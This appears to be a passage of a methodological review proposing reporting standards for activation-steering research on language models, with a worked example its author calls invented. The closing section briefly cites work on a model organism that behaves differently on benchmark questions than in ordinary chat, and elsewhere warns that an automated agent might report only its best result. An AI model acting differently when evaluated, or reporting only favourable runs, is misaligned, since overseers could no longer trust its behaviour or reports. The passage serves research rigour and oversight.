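The social-science project also included such a test. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that at least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. Only 34% of reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74% led to the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. A qualitative conclusion can therefore hold even when reanalysis changes the effect size. This is a reason to be more cautious about a paper's claim that one steering method beats another by 5% than about its claim that both work.

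### CONSORT in clinical trials

Doctors often couldn't tell from a trial report how researchers had assigned patients to treatments, or what had happened to those who dropped out. Without these details, a badly run trial can look convincing. In 1996 a group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors published CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a diagram that tracks how many participants entered, left and completed the trial.

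The main evidence is *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that didn't on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. For example, trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain how they hid upcoming treatment assignments from the staff enrolling patients, and 61% more likely to explain how they chose the sample size.

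None of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT, so the journals that endorsed it may already have had stricter editors. Hopewell and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a causal effect. Three of the review's five authors also lead the group behind CONSORT. Still, the pattern is consistent enough to make some benefit likely.

The benefit varied by item. Papers in endorsing journals were no better at describing the treatment, perhaps because papers everywhere already described it fairly well. In a steering paper, the equivalent would be describing the vector, layer and strength. The 2025 version asks for more detail about the treatment, including how staff actually delivered it. It also asks how the researchers assessed harms and what they changed after the trial began.

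A well-known checklist doesn't guarantee compliance. According to *The effect of the CONSORT statement*, only 263 of 469 trials examined in 2009 included the participant diagram, 13 years after CONSORT first appeared. Many journals counted as endorsers because their instructions to authors recommended the checklist, and the 2012 review could not determine how many editors enforced it. The review's findings therefore probably understate what a strictly enforced checklist could do.

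### Checklists and shared code in machine learning

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 that covered details such as the range of settings authors had tried, the number of runs and the computing resources used. The conference also began to encourage authors to share code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues later reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. Because the two changes happened at the same time, the increase can't be credited to the checklist alone.

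In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning in other fields. One of its main targets is leakage, where information from the test data influences the model or its settings and makes the results look better than they are. Choosing a steering layer by its performance on the test questions is a mild form of leakage.

Neither checklist guarantees that shared code works. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, tested this for papers from the ICSE software-engineering conference from 2015 to 2024. Of 1,372 papers, 1,085 linked to code or data, and 796 had accessible material with something to run. The researchers sampled 100 of those 796.

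| Outcome | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 36 |
| Ran in part | 24 |
| Ran fully, results matched the paper | 14 |
| Ran fully, results differed | 12 |
| Ran fully, no way to check the results | 12 |
| Ran fully, no output | 2 |

If the sample is representative, an outsider could fully reproduce about 8% of all the conference's papers (14% of 796, or 111 papers). Newer code was not clearly better. Of the packages from 2021, 8 of 11 ran fully, compared with 7 of 22 from 2024. The researchers usually stopped after four hours of troubleshooting, so a few more packages might have run if they had spent longer.

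Many of the obstacles were trivial. In one case, a missing command option produced a misleading "division by zero" error that took five hours to trace. Documentation made the clearest difference. Packages that described their purpose, system requirements, installation, commands and expected results ran 86% of the time, while those with none of this never ran. Careful researchers probably write both better documentation and better code, so requiring documentation might raise the success rate by less than this difference.

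The social-science project also had more success reproducing papers that shared both data and code. Analysts got approximately the published result for 91% of these papers, but for only 38% of those whose datasets they had to rebuild from public sources. Reproducing these results mostly meant rerunning a statistical analysis, which is easier than getting an old software tool to work again.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) found 18 studies that used OpenAI models and seemed to have shared everything needed to reproduce their results. Only five could be run. Two of those reproduced in part and three did not reproduce. One of the three had reported that GPT-4 translated Python programs into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time, but 15 new runs gave about 46% to 55%. The original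 paper hadn't named the exact version of GPT-4, so its figure may have been right for a version the new team didn't use.

Steering research has an advantage here, because it requires access to a model's internal activations, so researchers usually work with downloadable weights that don't change. But many of them score the results with a commercial model, which its owner can update or withdraw. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the models that scored DoLa's free-text answers.

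Conferences award badges to papers whose materials pass a review. Angermeir and colleagues checked papers with a badge for reusable materials and found that about half no longer met the badge's requirements a year later. Four papers had incomplete materials, three had materials that didn't work, and one lacked adequate instructions. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) reviewed 640 papers and likewise concluded that badges often show that materials exist but not that they run. They propose replacing the yes-or-no badge with graded levels. This would tell readers more, but someone would still have to run the code, and rerun it as the software it depends on changes.

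### What replication costs, and what AI agents change

Muttakin and colleagues spent about 650 hours on their 100 packages, or 46 hours for each one that fully reproduced. Angermeir and colleagues limited themselves to $500 per study, so they repeated the translation experiment 15 times instead of the usual 30. The social-science project involved 865 researchers, and the US Defense Department's research agency helped fund it.

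Small teams can't work on that scale, and some reforms would multiply the work an ordinary paper requires. Repeating Hundia and colleagues' 110-run search with three chat templates and three random seeds would take 990 runs for each behaviour and model. Requiring this of every steering paper would favour large laboratories, including those whose results most need outside checks.

AI agents could remove much of the labour, since they can often install old software, trace errors and rerun experiments unattended. In *J-space, open models*, Elie used an agent to follow up a 2026 Anthropic paper on what it calls a verbalizable workspace. Anthropic had found that the middle layers of its own closed models contain directions that steer the output towards particular words. Elie, who isn't an expert in the field, suggested some questions and let an AI model called Fable propose others, run experiments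 on open models almost autonomously, and write most of the article. Elie says there would never have been time to do this by hand.

In one experiment, the agent measured how long a push to the activations keeps affecting the output. In six models, using texts of 128 tokens, the effect seemed to level off in the middle layers. In a Qwen model, the effect 96 tokens after the push was still 56% of its size at 12 tokens. But in a 128-token text, only the effects of pushes within the first 32 tokens can be measured 96 tokens later, and early tokens may behave differently from the rest. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the figure fell to 26%, and the effect kept shrinking with distance. Other findings still held, including a sharp drop in the effect at the boundary between the middle and late layers.

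The article reports that every number was recalculated from the stored result files. This helps catch invented or miscopied figures, which are a risk when an AI model writes the text. But the 56% would still have passed this check, because the number was correct and the problem was that the texts were too short. To catch that mistake, a person or an AI had to ask what else could make the curve flat.

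To check an agent's replication, a reviewer therefore needs to rerun its code and also know which parts of the original experiment the agent changed to make it run. Muttakin and colleagues sometimes had to edit source code, and an agent that does this could alter the experiment without anyone noticing. Having a second agent write new code from the paper's description would catch some errors, though two agents built on the same model might misread the same sentence. Of the 40 packages that ran fully, 12 lacked information about how to verify the results, and automation cannot recover information that was never recorded.

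Making experiments easier to run also makes flexible analysis easier. At a 5% significance threshold, a student who tries ten independent analyses by hand has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. An agent that tries 100 overnight has a 99.4% chance, and may report only the best result. Readers can allow for this only if the paper includes the agent's log of every run, including the failures.

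## A reporting standard for steering claims

Steering has no established reporting standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of research on how neural networks work internally, lists reporting practices among the things the field still needs. But steering researchers have already published many parts of a standard, and the rest can come from the settings that complicated the retests.

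### What researchers have already recommended

Early recommendations were mostly about what to test. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, asked researchers to compare methods on shared benchmarks, look for and publish cases where their methods fail, and report how much steering degrades the model. They suggested measuring degradation with small versions of popular benchmarks and with perplexity on high-quality text, both of which take little compute. They noted that a rise in perplexity isn't always a sign of damage, because a model steered away from toxicity should assign toxic text a lower probability.

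*Steering off Course* ends by calling for tests on many models and tasks, since models with minor differences can respond very differently to steering. Hao and colleagues, who began a practical guide to CAA, found little benefit from using more than about 80 to 100 contrast pairs. Their vectors also made no obvious difference on 540 questions they wrote to resemble what users might ask. Tests should therefore include prompts unlike the ones used to produce the vector.

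In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer something close to the shared benchmark that Braun and colleagues wanted. They compare 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, on 15 measures. They plot each method's effect against its side effects over a range of strengths, so no method's result depends on one lucky setting. In both models they tested, every activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects. But both are Gemma 2 models, so the benchmark doesn't yet meet the call for variety.

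General machine learning checklists can miss steering altogether. One item on the NeurIPS checklist is whether a paper specifies "all the training and test details". *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers "not applicable" because the work involved no training. A CAA paper could give the same answer and leave out the layer, the steering strength and the chat template.

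The closest thing to a steering checklist is a six-step protocol by Luo and colleagues:

1. Decide in advance how much the steering may disturb unrelated text.
2. Set the strength of every vector, including the controls, to reach that level, without looking at the behaviour scores.
3. Plot each vector's effect against its similarity to the real steering vector.
4. Check how much of the real vector remains in controls built from the same contrast pairs.
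5. Report separate claims separately, for each model and layer.
6. Before concluding that a vector has no specific effect, check that the test could have detected one.

The protocol requires steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 for a positive claim and steps 4 and 6 for a negative one. It is a strong test of whether an effect is specific to a particular vector, but it doesn't cover software, chat templates or prompting baselines.

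Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, cover interpretability more broadly. They ask researchers to report interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured format, so that an auditor can recompute the statistics. Their only advice specific to steering is to test it on diverse benchmarks. They present these guidelines as examples. Their main proposal is a public platform where researchers would post replications and failures and debate what the guidelines should be.

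### Thirteen things to report

The list below combines these proposals with the settings that caused trouble in the retests. The word "new" marks anything that doesn't come from a published proposal or an existing paper's practice.

1. Model and software. Give the exact checkpoint, tokenizer, numerical precision and library versions. Lan and colleagues' sample audit fixes most of these first, so that a different result in a rerun means something. Also state whether layer numbers start at 0 or 1 (new), because two teams can otherwise steer neighbouring layers under the same number.

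2. Contrast pairs and extraction token. Publish every pair and show the token whose activation went into the vector. Deshpande and colleagues list such choices and mark each one as varied or fixed, which tells readers what the team never tested. Yang and colleagues also rebuild vectors from different samples of the same size, to see how much the effect depends on which examples went in.

3. Layer and how the team chose it. Raj never changed a setting after a poor test result. Where a team did choose after seeing results, it should say so. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports running every experiment at two layers of a Gemma model and keeping the layer that showed more of the effect under study. It also warns that choosing layers by favourable outcomes could introduce bias.

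4. Strength with its unit. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer:

   relative strength = |α| × ‖v‖ / typical activation length

   Papers should give all three numbers on the right (new), so that another team can convert between conventions.

5. Tokens steered (new). State whether the software adds the vector to the prompt, the reply or both, since this affected how well Qwen named injected concepts.

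6. Prompts and chat template. Print them in full, including the system message and every line break (new), because the template determines which token comes last. Lan and colleagues recommend testing several templates.

7. Decoding, seeds and judge. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same prompts and sampling settings with and without steering, and derives each seed from the trial's own details, so anyone can rerun a single trial. If an LLM judge scores the replies, report its version and instructions and compare it with human labels. Luo and colleagues set a pass mark of 0.80 for that comparison, and their judge scored 0.56.

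8. Results for each input, with intervals. Publish the steered and unsteered score for every input, and count the inputs that moved the wrong way (new), since an average can hide them. Compute the confidence interval by resampling inputs, as Raj does. Ten replies to one question say little about other questions, so resampling individual replies would make the interval too narrow.

9. Control directions. Luo and colleagues match controls by how much they disturb unrelated text, because vectors of equal length can disturb it very differently. For small pushes the disturbance grows with the square of the strength, so a control that disturbs the text a quarter as much needs twice the strength. The number of controls also matters. If none of B controls matches the real vector, the p-value is 1/(B + 1). With 100 controls in each of three families, correcting for three comparisons gives 3/101, or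 about 3%, which could never meet the team's 1% threshold. They used 320. They also recommend publishing each control's cosine similarity with the real vector, which was above 0.5 for a quarter of the controls with shuffled labels in their main test.

10. A tuned prompting baseline. Yang and colleagues include both a fixed instruction and a prompt that a language model writes for each concept. The prompt should get as many attempts as the vector (new), because a weak prompt makes any vector look useful.

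11. Side effects, at the strength that produced the main result. Braun and colleagues' general checks belong here, and so do Goyal and Daumé's tests of related behaviour and adversarial prompts. Each vector needs its own measurements. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 66.1% without steering, 60.8% when steered to be concise, and 24.7% when steered to be educational.

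12. Failed settings. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports 35 steered conditions, including all those for "persistence", a trait that the steering failed to change. The best of these had a p-value of 0.056. That looks like a near miss until the reader knows that 35 attempts lower the threshold to 0.05/35, or 0.0014.

13. Vectors, code and outputs. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes up about 16 kilobytes, so file size is no reason to leave it out. Releasing it (new) lets another team check separately whether the vector works and whether the published recipe produces it.

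### Matching the evidence to the claim

Not every paper needs all 13 items. The division below is new, but it builds on distinctions from Luo and colleagues and from Goyal and Daumé.

| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| The vector changes the behaviour | Items 1–8, 12 and 13 |
| Steering is a good way to get the behaviour | The above, plus prompting (10) and side effects (11) |
| The effect is specific | Items 1–8, 12 and 13, plus controls (9) and side effects (11) |
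| The vector is the model's representation of the concept | Everything needed for specificity, plus tests that rival explanations would fail |

A claim that a steering vector is specific needs both controls and tests for side effects, because a vector can pass one and fail the other. "Specific" can mean that other vectors would not have had the same effect, which controls test, or that this vector has no other effects, which tests for side effects check.

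Luo and colleagues, for example, tested their vector against sycophancy in two models on 64 facts, with two measures for each model. Such a vector should help a model stick to the facts when the user is wrong, without making it contradict a user who is right. When the user was wrong, the score for the correct answer rose in all four cases. When the user was right, it fell in three of the four. In those three cases, the vector seems to have made the model more inclined to disagree with the user, which would have looked like success if the test had included only mistaken users.

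Researchers who claim that a vector represents something have to name the most plausible rival explanation and run a test that can distinguish the two. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) does this for a vector meant to represent what kind of reply a user wants. The vector might only have changed the opening words, which then shaped the rest of the reply. Three results count against this explanation. The vector was nearly perpendicular to the direction that promotes those opening words. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effect was just as large with the first sentence of the reply removed. Steering with a vector of the same length in the opening-words direction did not reproduce the effect. These tests exclude this rival explanation, but others may remain.

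Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a general rule for such claims. Authors should state whether their claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For instance, if steering with an SAE feature changes the output, the feature evidently affects behaviour, but the result doesn't show that the SAE has found the units the model uses, which is a separate assumption.

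Lin and Liu searched the text of ten interpretability papers and found no section listing such assumptions. They report the same result for another audit of 30 papers, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't normally reveal such a section. The smaller audit is therefore better evidence, though Lin and Liu chose its papers by hand.

Claims that steering doesn't work need support too. Luo and colleagues' sixth step is to add vectors with a known similarity to the real one and see how similar they have to be for the test to detect them. If the test misses even close copies, its negative result is weak evidence.

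### A worked example

Suppose a team wants a chat model to respond "I don't know" to questions that have no answer, such as questions about a person who doesn't exist. This example, including its numbers, is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and software | Example-8B Chat, version 1.2, 16-bit; 32 layers, numbered from 1; library version 5.0 |
| 2. Pairs and token | 200 questions, each with an instruction to admit ignorance and an instruction to guess; last token before the reply |
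| 3. Layer | 16; largest gain on 100 separate questions among three layers and three strengths, with at most 5% of replies incoherent |
| 4. Strength | 0.5 × a vector of length 8; median activation length 40; relative strength 10% |
| 5. Tokens steered | Last token of the prompt and every token of the reply |
| 6. Prompts | Question alone, no system message; full template in the released files |
| 7. Decoding and judge | Temperature 0.7, up to 200 tokens, seeds 1–5; judge agrees with human labels on 188 of 200 replies |
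| 8. Results | Admits ignorance on 31% of replies without steering and 58% with it; change +27 points (95% interval 22 to 32); of 300 questions, 171 rose, 90 stayed the same and 39 fell |
| 9. Controls | 40 random vectors: −4 to +5 points; 40 vectors from unrelated sentence pairs: −9 to +12 points |
| 10. Prompting | Best of nine prompts: 61% |
| 11. Side effects | General knowledge 64% before, 63% after; wrongly says "I don't know" to answerable questions 4% before, 11% after (6% with the best prompt) |
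| 12. Failed settings | Incoherent text at relative strength 20% in layers 16 and 20; same recipe in a 3-billion-parameter model: +2 points (−3 to 7) |
| 13. Files | Vector, pairs, code and every reply |

The behavioural claim holds for this model. Scores fall on 39 questions with steering, but sampled replies vary from run to run, so the team reruns the unsteered model with five new seeds for comparison. Scores fall on 24 questions in that comparison, so chance could account for many of the 39 drops, but probably not all.

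No control came close to +27 points. With 40 controls in a family, the p-value is 1/41, and doubling it because there are two families gives 0.049. This is just under the usual 5% threshold, so the team has good reason to think that most vectors would not have had this effect.

A bigger problem is that steering also makes the model deny knowledge it has. The rate of "I don't know" answers rose from 4% to 11% on answerable questions, an increase of 1.09 in log-odds. This is close to the increase of 1.12 on unanswerable questions, where the rate rose from 31% to 58%. The vector may therefore make "I don't know" more likely by the same amount in log-odds on every question. The team can't claim that it makes the model better at recognising what it doesn't know, even though it beat all 80 controls. Prompting had about the same benefit with less harm, so it is also the better choice in practice.

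The multiverse for this experiment fits in one table, which shows the change in percentage points for every combination of three layers, three relative strengths and three prompts, with one reply to each of the 300 test questions. An asterisk marks combinations where more than 5% of the replies were incoherent.

| Layer | Relative strength | Question alone | Reworded question | With a system message |
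|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| 12 | 10% | +13 | +11 | +6 |
| 12 | 20% | +21 | +17 | +12 |
| 16 | 5% | +12 | +10 | +5 |
| 16 | 10% | +27 | +24 | +9 |
| 16 | 20% | +34* | +30* | +16* |
| 20 | 5% | +5 | +5 | +2 |
| 20 | 10% | +14 | +12 | −3 |
| 20 | 20% | +8* | +3* | −6* |

Of the 21 combinations without an asterisk, 20 are positive, with a median of +10. The main result, +27, is the highest. The team chose the layer and strength on other questions, as a user could, so this isn't suspicious in itself. But a user can't choose how other people word their questions and may need a system message for other reasons, so the most informative comparison is along the row for layer 16 at 10%. In that row, rewording the question hardly changes the effect, but adding a system message cuts it from 27 points to 9. The abstract should say that the result applies to chats without a system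 message.

### Is this too expensive?

The example requires about 45,400 replies, not counting the knowledge test and the smaller model. At no more than 200 tokens each, that is about 9 million tokens, which would take about 76 minutes on a machine that generates 2,000 tokens a second. The 80 controls account for 24,000 of the replies and the multiverse for 9,000. A team making only the behavioural claim would need only about 5,500 replies.

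The computing needed rises quickly with larger models, longer replies and more behaviours. A team can reduce it most by searching less, for instance by ranking layers from the training activations, as Hundia and colleagues do. It can also run the multiverse on fewer questions, since the purpose is to find large differences. Most of the 13 items need no extra computing. The template, the token and the vector's length take minutes to record during the experiment, but may be impossible to recover a year later.

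### Early results

Lan and colleagues discuss the objections that interpretability is too young for standards and that standards discourage new ideas. They answer that guidelines should start as drafts, cover only the minimum and change as the field learns. This answer is convincing for reporting rules, because requiring authors to state the unit of steering strength doesn't stop anyone from trying a new method. It would be less convincing for a rule requiring 80 controls for every exploratory result.

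A blog post or pilot study could use a shorter version:

- the model, layer, relative strength and steered tokens
- one full prompt, with its template
- the number of prompts tested and the result for each
- the number of other settings and vectors tried
- an unsteered comparison
- the word "pilot" wherever the result appears

*Under Pressure* (2026) comes close to meeting this standard. It tests steering on four prompts, gives the layer and strength, and calls the test a pilot. That label is important with so few prompts because, if a vector had no consistent effect and the output for each prompt was equally likely to move either way, all four would move in the intended direction one time in 16.

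Checklists can also become a formality, as Lin and Liu acknowledge about their own proposal. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI system that reviews interpretability research against a checklist, including whether the code runs and whether effect sizes and significance support the claims. Its developers report anecdotally that the system can find even more problems without the checklist. Reviewers should therefore use a list like the one above to make sure the record is complete, and judge the experiment separately.

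### What developers of closed models can disclose

A developer that steers its own model for a system card can't release the vector or the activations without disclosing part of the model. It can publish much of the rest, because relative figures reveal little about the weights. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how this could look. It reports that its model adds a marker to 98.2% of replies to benchmark questions but to only 4.4% of replies to ordinary chat prompts.

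The paper gives strength as 4%, 8% or 12% of the median activation length at each steered layer. It lists the 11 groups of six layers that were tested and states the rule for choosing among them, which was to pick the group that changed the marker rate most while lowering accuracy by no more than 5 points. One vector, at 8% in layers 20 to 40, lowered the marker rate to 76.0% and accuracy from 74.8% to 73.5%. A developer could publish a table like this about a closed model, giving layers as a percentage of depth if the exact layer numbers are sensitive.

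A system card that relies on steering should include:

- every contrast pair, including those for the controls
- the relative length of each vector and control at each steered layer, not just at the middle one
- how many vectors, layers and strengths the developer tried, and the rule for choosing among them
- the number of runs and the number of misaligned actions for the unsteered model, each vector and each control
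- the change in the log-probability of the misaligned action, for actions too rare to count
- the share of garbled replies and the scores on ordinary tasks, at the same setting
- whether training included scenarios similar to the test

The last item is included because Anthropic was late to disclose information about Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. The figures for each control are the most urgent item, given the book-shelf vector's effect on GLM-5.

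Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's measurements. But they could repeat the procedure on an open model at the same relative strength and depth, and see whether the controls were as strong as the vectors they were meant to check. A developer could also let an outside group choose some of the control pairs before the tests begin, and the group wouldn't need access to the model to do this.
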